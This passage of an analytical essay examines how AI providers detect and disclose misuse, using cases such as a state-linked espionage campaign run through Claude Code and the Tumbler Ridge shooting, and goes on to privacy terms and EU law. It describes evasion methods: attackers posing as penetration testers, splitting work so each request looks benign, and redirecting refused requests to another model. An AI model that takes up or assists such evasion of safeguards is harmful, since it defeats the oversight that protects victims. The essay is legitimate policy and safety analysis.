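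OpenAI gives less detail about how it detects misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two Cambodian fraud operations at length without explaining how the company first noticed either, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) does the same with the two Chinese influence campaigns it covers. OpenAI often writes only that it banned "a cluster" of accounts, as it did in August in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

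Google has an additional source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from those investigations, from Google's Gemini models and from the group's own research. The investigations help Google find AI misuse by starting from the victims. In May, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a previously unknown software exploit, probably developed with AI, and may have prevented its widespread use. But because Google combines these sources, its findings are little help in judging how well it monitors Gemini. Its latest report, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers other companies' tools.

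The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about ten cases. The last column is partly a judgment from their descriptions.

| Case | Provider | Accounts banned | First noticed through | Known duration | Where the misuse showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic | Not stated | Sustained activity | Not stated | Many requests together |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 1 | Tip from researchers | Not stated | Single requests |
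| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated | Single requests |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic | 29 used | Internal investigation | Not stated | Single requests |
| Rocket guidance software in Yemen | Anthropic | Not stated | Internal investigation | Not stated | Many sessions together |
| Grant application for virus research | Anthropic | Not stated | Blocked request | Not stated | One request and the institution behind it |
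| Fake dating apps | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | At least two weeks | Outside the individual chats |
| Attacks on European political parties | Anthropic | None stated; used stolen keys | Not stated | About a month | Not stated |
| Romance scam in Indonesia | OpenAI | A cluster and one API customer | Not stated | Not stated | Some single requests |
| Posts against American data centres | OpenAI | A cluster | Not stated | Not stated | Some single requests |

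Several of these offenders barely hid what they were doing. Some of the Cambodian scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The person behind the Bangladeshi operation used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines and three invented stories at a time from Claude. A good classifier could have flagged either case from one conversation.

The Bangladeshi operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches. If each batch was a separate conversation, reviewers reading a random 1% of Claude's conversations would have had a 63% chance of seeing at least one batch. Anthropic doesn't report whether its classifiers missed the early batches or flagged them and no one acted.

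Other cases support linking sessions. The Yemeni group divided its work so that no single session revealed its aim. A Russian procurement manager seeking parts for defence customers sent requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, all of which looked mundane.

A Chinese studio's dating apps show that reading more conversations doesn't always help detect misuse. The studio used Claude to run over 4,700 fake profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The apps told customers that everyone was human and charged them to keep chatting. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, so reviewers who read one in 10,000 would have seen around 236. They would probably have found nothing wrong with nearly all of them, because the instructions looked like those of any companion app and the deception wasn't visible in the chats. Anthropic notes that it often catches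 accounts like these through signs of account abuse, such as the resale networks they use, rather than the content of their messages.

Anthropic does not report that any of the 14 cases began with a random audit. This is only weak evidence against audits, because nobody outside the company knows whether it runs them on any scale.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is a cyberattack that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

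The attackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people approved the main steps.

Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers posed as penetration testers, the innocent users who are hardest to tell apart from attackers. Reviewers who read a random 1% of the requests would have seen dozens from the attackers at the busiest times, but each would have looked like a penetration tester's work.

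Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, and explains only that the campaign's "sustained nature" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It published the case on 13 November. The next day, it corrected the reported speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

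This is good evidence that analysing activity over time can reveal an attack whose parts look harmless. It doesn't show how much history Anthropic needed. The signal could have been a pattern over weeks, or a burst of requests in one afternoon, which a provider could notice with very short retention. Speed has become a weaker signal since then, because many honest customers now run teams of agents that work just as fast.

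Anthropic also omits the date the attack began. From the published account, it could have begun two days before Anthropic noticed it or months earlier, in June, so the case can't show whether Anthropic's monitoring was fast enough to prevent much harm. Anthropic evidently thought its detection could be better, since it later improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

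### A blocked request that exposed a network

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work would take place at a military institute.

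Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform sent their traffic through American servers and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content. Its developers had also built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

The classifier had already stopped Claude from helping with the grant, but Anthropic would have missed the platform if it had not investigated further. Providers therefore have good reason to investigate some refused requests.

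Anthropic banned the accounts and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through business partners with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that it needs at least basic data retention to identify this kind of misuse. It had spent the summer defending a retention rule that many customers disliked, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the case supports its argument. Monitoring that alerts only the customer would have helped little, because the customer was running the platform.

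It is also unclear what counts as misuse in this case. Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm, and it withholds their names and countries. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Two careful reviewers could disagree about which of the rest were violations, and therefore about how many the classifier had missed.

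### What happens outside the provider's view

OpenAI banned one account belonging to someone linked to Chinese law enforcement. This person tried to use ChatGPT for a campaign against Japan's prime minister in mid-October 2025, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The model refused to help plan the campaign.

The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned from these reports that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines.

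OpenAI's model refused the request, but the campaign went ahead. OpenAI discovered the scale of the operation because one participant used the model to help write reports. If the participant had written them without it, OpenAI would have had nothing to find, however much traffic it reviewed.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of the centre's published material was real research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Reviewing conversations would not have identified that research as part of a covert campaign.

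### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack.

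OpenAI has confirmed that it found the account in June 2025 through "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. It also confirmed that it considered referring her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that her activity didn't meet its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

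The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account, which Israel National News summarises. Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days, which set off automated alerts. Some OpenAI employees wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the messages didn't show an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting, as the police confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

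OpenAI's monitoring worked in this case. Its software flagged the account, people investigated it, and the company closed it. Reading more conversations or keeping them longer probably wouldn't have changed the decision in June. If OpenAI failed, it failed to act on what it had found, which a provider can fix without scanning more.

OpenAI's decision not to tell the police is harder to judge than it looks in hindsight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users a year describe gun violence over several days and one of them later attacks people. With a threshold low enough to include that person, OpenAI might also report the other 999 to the police, though many of them were writing fiction or venting anger. OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts resembled Van Rootselaar's, so outsiders can't tell whether it ignored a rare warning or one of thousands. No one knows whether the police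 could have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had told them.

The Canadian government thought OpenAI should have done more. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, summoned company officials to Ottawa and demanded new safety measures, as Cheng and Jones (2026) reported for Reuters. OpenAI promised further steps and said that, under policy changes it had already made, it would have referred the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The government also threatened a new law, but OpenAI made the immediate changes itself. The company later made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but without a baseline, that number doesn't show how far it lowered its threshold.

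### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough analysis. It found the accounts through both automated safeguards and human investigations, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

The total also doesn't show what share of cyber offenders Anthropic's monitoring catches. The 832 bans would imply about 924 offending accounts if Anthropic caught 90% of them, and 83,200 if it caught 1%.

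A rise in bans is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that misuse has grown, that monitoring has improved, or that the same offenders are opening more accounts. One person in Bangladesh was responsible for 29 accounts. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude's abilities, used a network of 5,380 accounts, more than six times the number in the whole cyber study. Some banned accounts may not have been used for anything harmful. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

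The reports also lack the figures that would allow readers to compare the five approaches:

| Missing figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Conversations examined | How much traffic the provider covered for each case it found |
| Conversations people read | The privacy cost of finding each case |
| False flags | Precision, and how many innocent people came under suspicion |
| Date each case began | How long offenders worked before the provider noticed |
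| Cases that outsiders found first | Part of what the provider's own monitoring missed |

Anthropic admits to some failures. An Iranian operator built malware and phishing pages using free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller sessions. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. These are selected cases in which Anthropic eventually caught the offender, so they cannot be used to estimate how often misuse goes undetected.

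Providers have a good reason to keep some details secret. If Anthropic explained exactly which pattern exposed the espionage campaign, the next group would avoid it. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from yearly figures such as the number of conversations reviewers opened or the share of flags they dismissed.

### Estimating the cases that everybody missed

A provider can estimate how many cases of misuse it missed if someone else is also looking for them. The method is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

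Suppose a provider's classifiers find 60 criminal campaigns in a year. Outsiders, such as security companies and the police, separately find 40 campaigns that used the provider's model. The two lists have 24 campaigns in common.

| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers found it | 24 | 36 |
| Classifiers missed it | 16 | unknown |

The classifiers found 24 of the outsiders' 40 campaigns, or 60%. If they are equally good at finding campaigns that outsiders don't know about, their 60 finds are also 60% of the total, so there were about 100 campaigns. In general, if one source finds *n*₁ cases, another finds *n*₂, and *m* cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

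*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two sources together found 76 different campaigns, which leaves about 24 of an estimated 100 that neither found. Because these numbers are small, the 95% range for the total is roughly 81 to 118, accounting only for chance.

The calculation requires the two sources to be independent, meaning that a campaign found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Real sources are rarely independent.

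AI companies and outside researchers share tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's service, and it found the Central African one after a tip from researchers who investigate the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Suppose outsiders tip off the provider about eight of the 16 campaigns its classifiers missed, and the provider adds them to its list. The list now has 68 campaigns, 32 of which are also on the outsiders' list. The formula gives a total of 68 × 40 / 32 = 85, and the estimated number that both missed falls from 24 to nine. The lower estimate makes the provider's monitoring seem better, but the same 24 campaigns are still undetected.

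A provider can avoid this mistake by recording who found each case first. But it also has to know when entries on two lists describe the same campaign, which can be difficult when investigators use different names. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI matched banned accounts to activity that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had reported under the names UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. One clue was an email address that someone had apparently used both to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. Without clues like that, a provider could count one campaign as two, making the overlap between the lists too small and the estimate too high.

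Bans can also reduce the overlap, making a provider that acts quickly look worse than it is. Suppose the provider stops 12 of the 24 shared campaigns before outsiders notice them. The outsiders then find 28 campaigns, 12 of which are also on the provider's list, and the estimate rises to 60 × 28 / 12 = 140.

The most serious problem is that some campaigns are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 200 campaigns, and half are so careful that neither source finds them. The other half produce the numbers in the table. The formula still estimates 100 campaigns, with 24 missed, when 124 were actually missed. Comparing the two lists can't reveal the error, because the careful campaigns are on neither.

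Shared tips and hard-to-find cases both make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a rough minimum, but it would still be more informative than a count of bans. A provider could more easily publish a simpler version by recording, for each outside tip that proved correct, whether its own systems had already flagged the account. If they had flagged 30 out of 50, that would suggest a sensitivity of about 60% for the kinds of misuse that outsiders notice.

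The published cases can't show what share of misuse a company would find by itself. Anthropic found seven of its nine reported influence operations through its own work and two through tips, but that doesn't mean it would have found seven out of nine by itself. It doesn't report whether outsiders knew about the seven, or how many other tips concerned accounts it had already caught.

### What the law requires providers to report

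California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would fall below that level, with about 25 people injured in addition to the deaths, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The espionage campaign would almost certainly fall below it too. The public can't obtain companies' reports through records requests.

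The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, including a death or serious harm to someone's health that a model directly or indirectly caused. But this duty applies only after harm has happened, and providers can only report incidents they know about.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring the missing figures. The transparency reports it requires from companies must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. A company could base such an indicator on a count of successful appeals, which would capture some of its false alarms but none of the misuse it missed. None of these three laws requires a provider to publish how many private conversations its staff read, or how many cases it learned about only from outsiders.

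## What users are told and what they agree to

The law lets providers keep those figures private, but they must disclose what they may do with people's conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft spread this information across privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation. The terms for a person who chats at home differ from those for a company that builds a product on the same model.

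### Terms for consumers

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers ChatGPT users in Europe, and an OpenAI help page updated in early December explains when people may read users' chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) give similar terms for Claude and Gemini.

| | ChatGPT | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
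| What the provider checks | Any content on its services | Chats and coding sessions | Chats, including temporary ones |
| Ordinary storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Storage of flagged or reviewed chats | No fixed limit if OpenAI bans the content or account | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for classifier scores | Up to 3 years once a person has reviewed the chat |
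| When people may read chats | To investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or improve models | To enforce the usage policy, or when the user shares a chat as feedback | To enforce the rules, protect people or improve Google's services |
| What the user can refuse | Model improvement | Model improvement | Model improvement |
| Date of terms | 24 August and 2 December 2026 | Undated | 27 March and 5 May 2026 |

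Microsoft stores conversations with Copilot, its consumer assistant, for 18 months by default, according to an undated support page. It uses them to prevent abuse, among other purposes, and users can separately opt out of having them used for training.

Anthropic may keep the scores for seven years. At the earlier example's rate of 1,000 false alarms a day, a provider that did so would hold about 2.6 million records of innocent conversations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but can reconnect them to enforce its rules. Google also disconnects chats from accounts before it sends them to outside reviewers, so deleting a chat later doesn't delete the reviewed copy.

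These pages are sometimes incomplete. An undated Anthropic page lists only the two reasons in the table for its employees to see a conversation. But Anthropic also has people review chats to improve its models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this applies to users who let Anthropic train on their chats. Anthropic may not count a chat without account details as the user's conversation, but few readers of the page would guess that.

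### Opting out of training doesn't stop monitoring

People may still read a user's chats after the user turns off training. OpenAI lets staff and contractors read ChatGPT conversations for four reasons, and turning off training removes only one of them. The other three still apply, including investigations of abuse. Google explains this more directly. If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google stops training its models on later chats but still uses them to protect people, "including with help from human reviewers".

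Temporary chats disappear from the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours.

Providers have a good reason to keep monitoring separate from the training opt-out. If one setting controlled both, competent fraudsters would turn it off. But when a woman opts out of training because she doesn't want a stranger to read about her miscarriage, someone checking for misuse may still read her conversation. She has little reason to suspect this if the setting only mentions improving the model.

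Safety work may also use chats from people who opted out of training. Google lists updating its safety classifiers as one way it protects people, separately from improving its models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, warns in its summary *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety Review Override* that Anthropic can still train on flagged chats after a user opts out. That conflicts with Anthropic's storage page, where the company promises not to train on the chats of users who turn the setting off and mentions no exception for flagged chats. If the summary is right, Anthropic can train on a chat that was flagged by mistake, even though the user opted out.

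### Terms for businesses and developers

Business customers can choose from more arrangements. Each service in the next table automatically checks what customers send. The entries for Anthropic combine *How long do you store my organization’s data?* with the company's rules for its most capable models. The entries for Google's developer service come from Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | What the provider keeps for monitoring | When people may read it | How a customer can refuse | Date of terms |
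|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days; longer if needed to prevent harm | During human review, unless the customer has an exemption | Get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention | 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days for most models, at least 30 for the most capable; flagged content up to 2 years and scores up to 7 | After an automated flag, for example, on the most capable models | Agree zero data retention, now temporary and limited on the most capable models | 9 June and 9 November 2026; storage page undated |
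| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs, 55 days | After a flag | No exemption listed | February 2026 |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | After a flag | Sign a Master Agreement | 23 November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, newest OpenAI and Anthropic models | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | After a flag | Get the model developer's approval for zero data retention | 23 November 2026 |
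| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Nothing from automated review of flagged content | When software is unsure or unavailable | Apply for modified abuse monitoring | July 2025 |

For most Claude models, Anthropic normally keeps a developer's requests for at most 30 days, but for those it calls Covered Models, it keeps them for at least 30 days. A customer who sees "30 days" on both policy pages could easily miss the difference.

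Chat products for workplaces have different terms. Claude for Work stores a company's chats until the company deletes them, and the same two-year and seven-year periods apply to flagged chats. In a ChatGPT business account, the employer's administrators may also open an employee's conversations, so the employee may have more reason to worry about a manager reading them than a reviewer at OpenAI.

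### OpenAI's logs and who can avoid them

OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for most API traffic. The logs can contain prompts, responses, and information derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI normally deletes the logs within 30 days, but keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. It keeps no such logs for a few services, including audio transcription and translation.

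Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention both exclude the customer's prompts and responses from these logs, except for images that may show child abuse. Some API features need to store content, for example so that a program can resume a conversation the next day. Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring can still use all of these features. Zero data retention blocks this storage in the main chat services, even if the customer's software is set to save responses.

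OpenAI may still hold some data under either arrangement. If a customer with zero data retention uses a feature that needs storage, such as uploaded files, OpenAI keeps that content. The wording on logs excludes only "customer content", so the logs may well still contain classifier results.

To get either exemption, a customer needs OpenAI's approval and must accept extra requirements. The documentation gives no minimum size or budget and refers eligibility questions to the sales team. Approved customers are responsible for making their own users follow OpenAI's rules. A developer who wants OpenAI to store data outside the United States also needs approval for one of its special retention arrangements.

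OpenAI can also withdraw either exemption for particular models, although Private Safety Processing may still keep the text from its staff.

### Microsoft's version

According to Microsoft's July 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, classifiers give each prompt and response a category of harm and a severity. Other software then looks for patterns in the customer's use, including how often harmful content appears and whether someone repeatedly tries to jailbreak the model.

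Microsoft may select flagged content for review by another AI model, which doesn't store the text. If that model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable, an employee may read the content on a secured computer after a manager approves the request. For services based in the European Economic Area, these employees work there too. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before suspending access.

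Microsoft customers with highly sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes human review. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, and that these customers should be ready to respond to a notice to avoid an interruption. If a hospital is wrongly flagged, the lack of human review protects its patients' privacy but also removes someone who might have spotted the mistake.

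Microsoft's warning is useful because it describes the downside of refusing human review, but it gives no figures, so a customer can't tell whether false alarms would rise by 2% or double. Microsoft has nevertheless accepted this trade-off for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. According to older documentation, it opted Copilot out of Azure OpenAI's human review and monitored it in real time instead.

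### Who gets to refuse

Google's cloud terms are the clearest example of how the choice depends on a customer's bargaining position. A company that signs up online accepts Google's standard terms, which let Google log its suspicious prompts and have employees read them. Companies that negotiate a Master Agreement, which are usually larger, are exempt by default when they use ordinary Gemini models.

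The same difference applies to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a model that Google considers more dangerous. Google may log all of the model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. Its software turns them into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are normally short, overlapping pieces of text that make near-copies easy to find, which would help detect an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of one prompt. Google may read flagged prompts from customers on its online terms, but customers with Master Agreements are again exempt from human review.

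The other providers also choose which customers can limit monitoring or data retention. Microsoft writes in newer documentation that "managed customers" may apply to modify monitoring. Anthropic or a cloud company contacts the organisations that can temporarily use Anthropic's best models without data retention, although other organisations can ask for the same access. Consumers can't apply for anything comparable. They can stop using the service or run an open model on their own computer, which takes some skill and usually means using a weaker model.

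Treating customers differently may be justified, because a provider can vet a bank and hold it to a contract, while an exemption open to everyone would attract offenders.

But size is a poor measure of how much privacy someone needs. A lawyer who works alone has the same duty of confidentiality as a firm with 1,000 partners, and a women's refuge may hold information that would do more harm if it leaked. Large organisations aren't always safe either, since a thief can steal a trusted company's access key. A fairer system would let small organisations qualify through a professional licence or a regulator's registration, though the provider would have to do more vetting.

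### People who never see the terms

When a user types a friend's secrets into a chatbot, only the user has the chance to read the privacy policy first. If a woman asks Claude whether her brother's messages suggest that he might hurt somebody, software scores the conversation and a person may read it, even though the brother has never used Claude.

Such details also turn up in ordinary work. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) examined conversations in WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' chats, and found identifying information in 48% of translation conversations and 16% of code-editing conversations. Some of it was presumably about the users themselves, but a letter that needs translating often names other people.

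Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* mentions a separate policy for non-users, which developed from a notice explaining how Anthropic's services might incidentally process non-users' personal data and what rights they had. The separate policy is better than nothing, but a non-user like the brother has no reason to look for it.

European law generally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else. It makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a provider could probably rely on that exception here. To inform everybody mentioned in its users' chats, the provider would have to identify them, which would be a far greater intrusion than the monitoring. Telling the brother could also put his sister in danger.

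The other group is people who use products built on a provider's model. A tenant who asks a landlord's app about a leaking roof may be talking to an OpenAI model without knowing it. OpenAI's European policy doesn't cover content that it processes for business customers, and PPC Land reports that Anthropic's policy has a similar exclusion. European law normally requires the landlord's company to tell the tenant what happens to the data. But the company may have bought the app from a software firm that rents the model through a cloud company, so its own staff might not know who can read a flagged message.

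### Legal bases in Europe

EU data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one basis, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it at any time.

A ChatGPT user can't refuse misuse monitoring and keep the service, so accepting the terms doesn't count as consent to monitoring under this standard. OpenAI doesn't claim that it does. To justify its work against misuse, it relies on legal obligations where it has them, and otherwise on its own and other people's "legitimate interests". Google also relies on legitimate interests to detect abuse and review flagged chats. According to PPC Land, Anthropic uses several legal bases to prevent abuse and enforce its rules, including legitimate interests. It also relies on consent when users choose to verify their identity with biometric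 data.

Consent would be a strange basis for catching offenders anyway, because they could withdraw it before they began. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must pass three tests:

1. It has a lawful and real interest, such as stopping fraud on its service.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, and nothing less intrusive would work as well.
3. The rights of the people affected don't outweigh the interest.

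The second test matters most in deciding how much traffic a provider should review. A real-time score is easy to defend if the provider would otherwise have no way to stop dangerous answers. Keeping everyone's text for 55 days is harder to justify if keeping it for 72 hours would catch the same offenders. Google uses both periods, for different services, and presumably has reasons for the difference, but it doesn't give them in its terms.

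The third test depends partly on what people reasonably expect, so a provider whose users don't know that strangers may read their chats has a weaker legal case as well as a public relations problem.

People can also object to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop, unless it has compelling reasons that override the person's rights or needs the data for legal claims. OpenAI and Google both tell European users about this right. Objecting to real-time classifiers would probably achieve little, since the company could argue that exempting anyone who objects would defeat the classifiers' purpose. A user might have more success objecting to two years of storage after a false alarm.

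European law gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life. To process it, a company needs both a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in legislation. People constantly discuss these subjects with chatbots, so the legality of scoring all traffic is less certain than a provider's list of legal bases suggests, at least until a court considers a case about it.

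### The duty to inform

When a company collects personal data from people, it must tell them who will receive it. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this duty in September 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The board had invited former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank to comment on their treatment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which its privacy notice hadn't mentioned.

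The Board argued that Deloitte couldn't identify anyone from the coded comments. According to Constantin, the court held that the duty to inform applies before any transfer and depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify people. The Board knew who had written the comments, so it should have told those people about Deloitte when it collected the comments.

The case concerned a law for EU institutions, but the rule for companies has nearly the same wording. Removing users' names before outside review, as OpenAI does for Project Lily, therefore doesn't by itself excuse an AI provider from telling users about the reviewers.

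The ruling doesn't settle the question for OpenAI, although Constantin suggests it does. A company may name categories of recipients instead of each one, and OpenAI's European policy tells users that it shares data with vendors, including providers of "support and safety services". A court would have to decide whether that is clear enough. The court that made the ruling also held, in a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, that employees acting on their company's instructions don't count as recipients. The ruling on Deloitte therefore matters more for contractors than for OpenAI's own safety team.

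European law gives users a right to know about monitoring but only a limited right to stop it. A provider can meet its duty to inform users without asking their permission.

### What users understand

Users may not take in what providers tell them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. In the terms of service, 98% of the students missed clauses about sharing data with employers and American intelligence and about handing over a first-born child as payment.

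*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policies often lacked essential information about what the companies did with users' data, so even people who read them could remain uninformed. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely.

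Interviews suggest that users fill such gaps with guesses. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 AI chatbot users and found that misleading design and mistaken ideas about how the systems worked limited their understanding of the privacy risks. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for mental health. Participants wrongly believed that the rules protecting what patients tell a licensed therapist also covered their chats.

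These interviews are too few to show how common such beliefs are, and the students weren't signing up for a chatbot they wanted to use. The research also concentrates on training and privacy in general. A survey could ask a representative sample of users whether they think software scores their chats, whether a person might read one, and whether turning off training prevents either. Without good published figures, a provider that claims its users expect misuse monitoring is guessing.

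Supporters of the present system can fairly say that nobody has to use a chatbot and that most people know companies look for crime on their services. Someone who knows this and keeps using one has accepted monitoring in an everyday sense, but has not thereby agreed to two years of storage or to a contractor reading the text. Most users have been given notice, and probably only a minority have read it. Since their agreement does little to justify monitoring, the case for it has to depend on whether it prevents enough harm.

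### How much a provider should disclose

Users could make a better-informed choice if providers gave them more detail. A therapist who knew that human reviewers read one in 100 flagged chats might choose differently from one who thought they read every flagged chat. Customers could also compare providers, and regulators could test whether a provider needs all the data it keeps.

But some details would help offenders. If a provider announced that its fraud classifier performed badly in Hungarian, scammers would start writing in Hungarian.

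Providers already publish some facts that could help an attacker. Anyone can learn from their terms that Google deletes some Gemini chats after 72 hours, that OpenAI keeps no abuse logs for audio transcription, and which of Google's customers are exempt from human review. People need these facts to protect their privacy, so providers are right to publish them despite the risk. But this makes it hard to accept security as a reason for withholding how many conversations human reviewers read, which would help an attacker much less.

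OpenAI tells consumers that it monitors and logs all access to their content, so it could probably easily count the conversations opened for each of its four reasons for access. If it published the counts, users would learn whether a stranger is more likely to read their chats to investigate abuse or to improve the model.

Counts for small categories need more care. If a provider reported that reviewers had opened only three conversations about nerve agents in a year, an attacker might conclude that nobody was looking. The provider could avoid this by reporting a total across all kinds of misuse, or a range such as "fewer than 1,000".

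A provider could also tell individual users when a person had read their conversation and found nothing wrong. Anthropic already offers eligible organisations logs of access to their data. Such a notice would show consumers more clearly than any policy that people read some conversations, and would let them complain about a mistake. But an offender who had fooled the reviewer would get the same notice, and would learn from it which conversation had attracted attention and that the disguise had worked.

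## The same traffic under each approach

Providers don't publish enough to compare the five approaches on real traffic, but one invented day can at least put them on equal terms. Every input here is an assumption:

- The provider handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are violating. One busy account holds 50 of those, and 50 other accounts hold one each, so there are 51 offenders.
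- The first automated check flags 90% of violating conversations and 0.1% of innocent ones. The second sees only what the first flagged, and keeps 90% of the violating and 1% of the innocent. Their errors are independent.
- Linking software compares each account's last 30 days. It wrongly refers 100 innocent accounts a day, and reviewers read ten conversations from each.
- Reviewers recognise every violation they read, at a minute per conversation.
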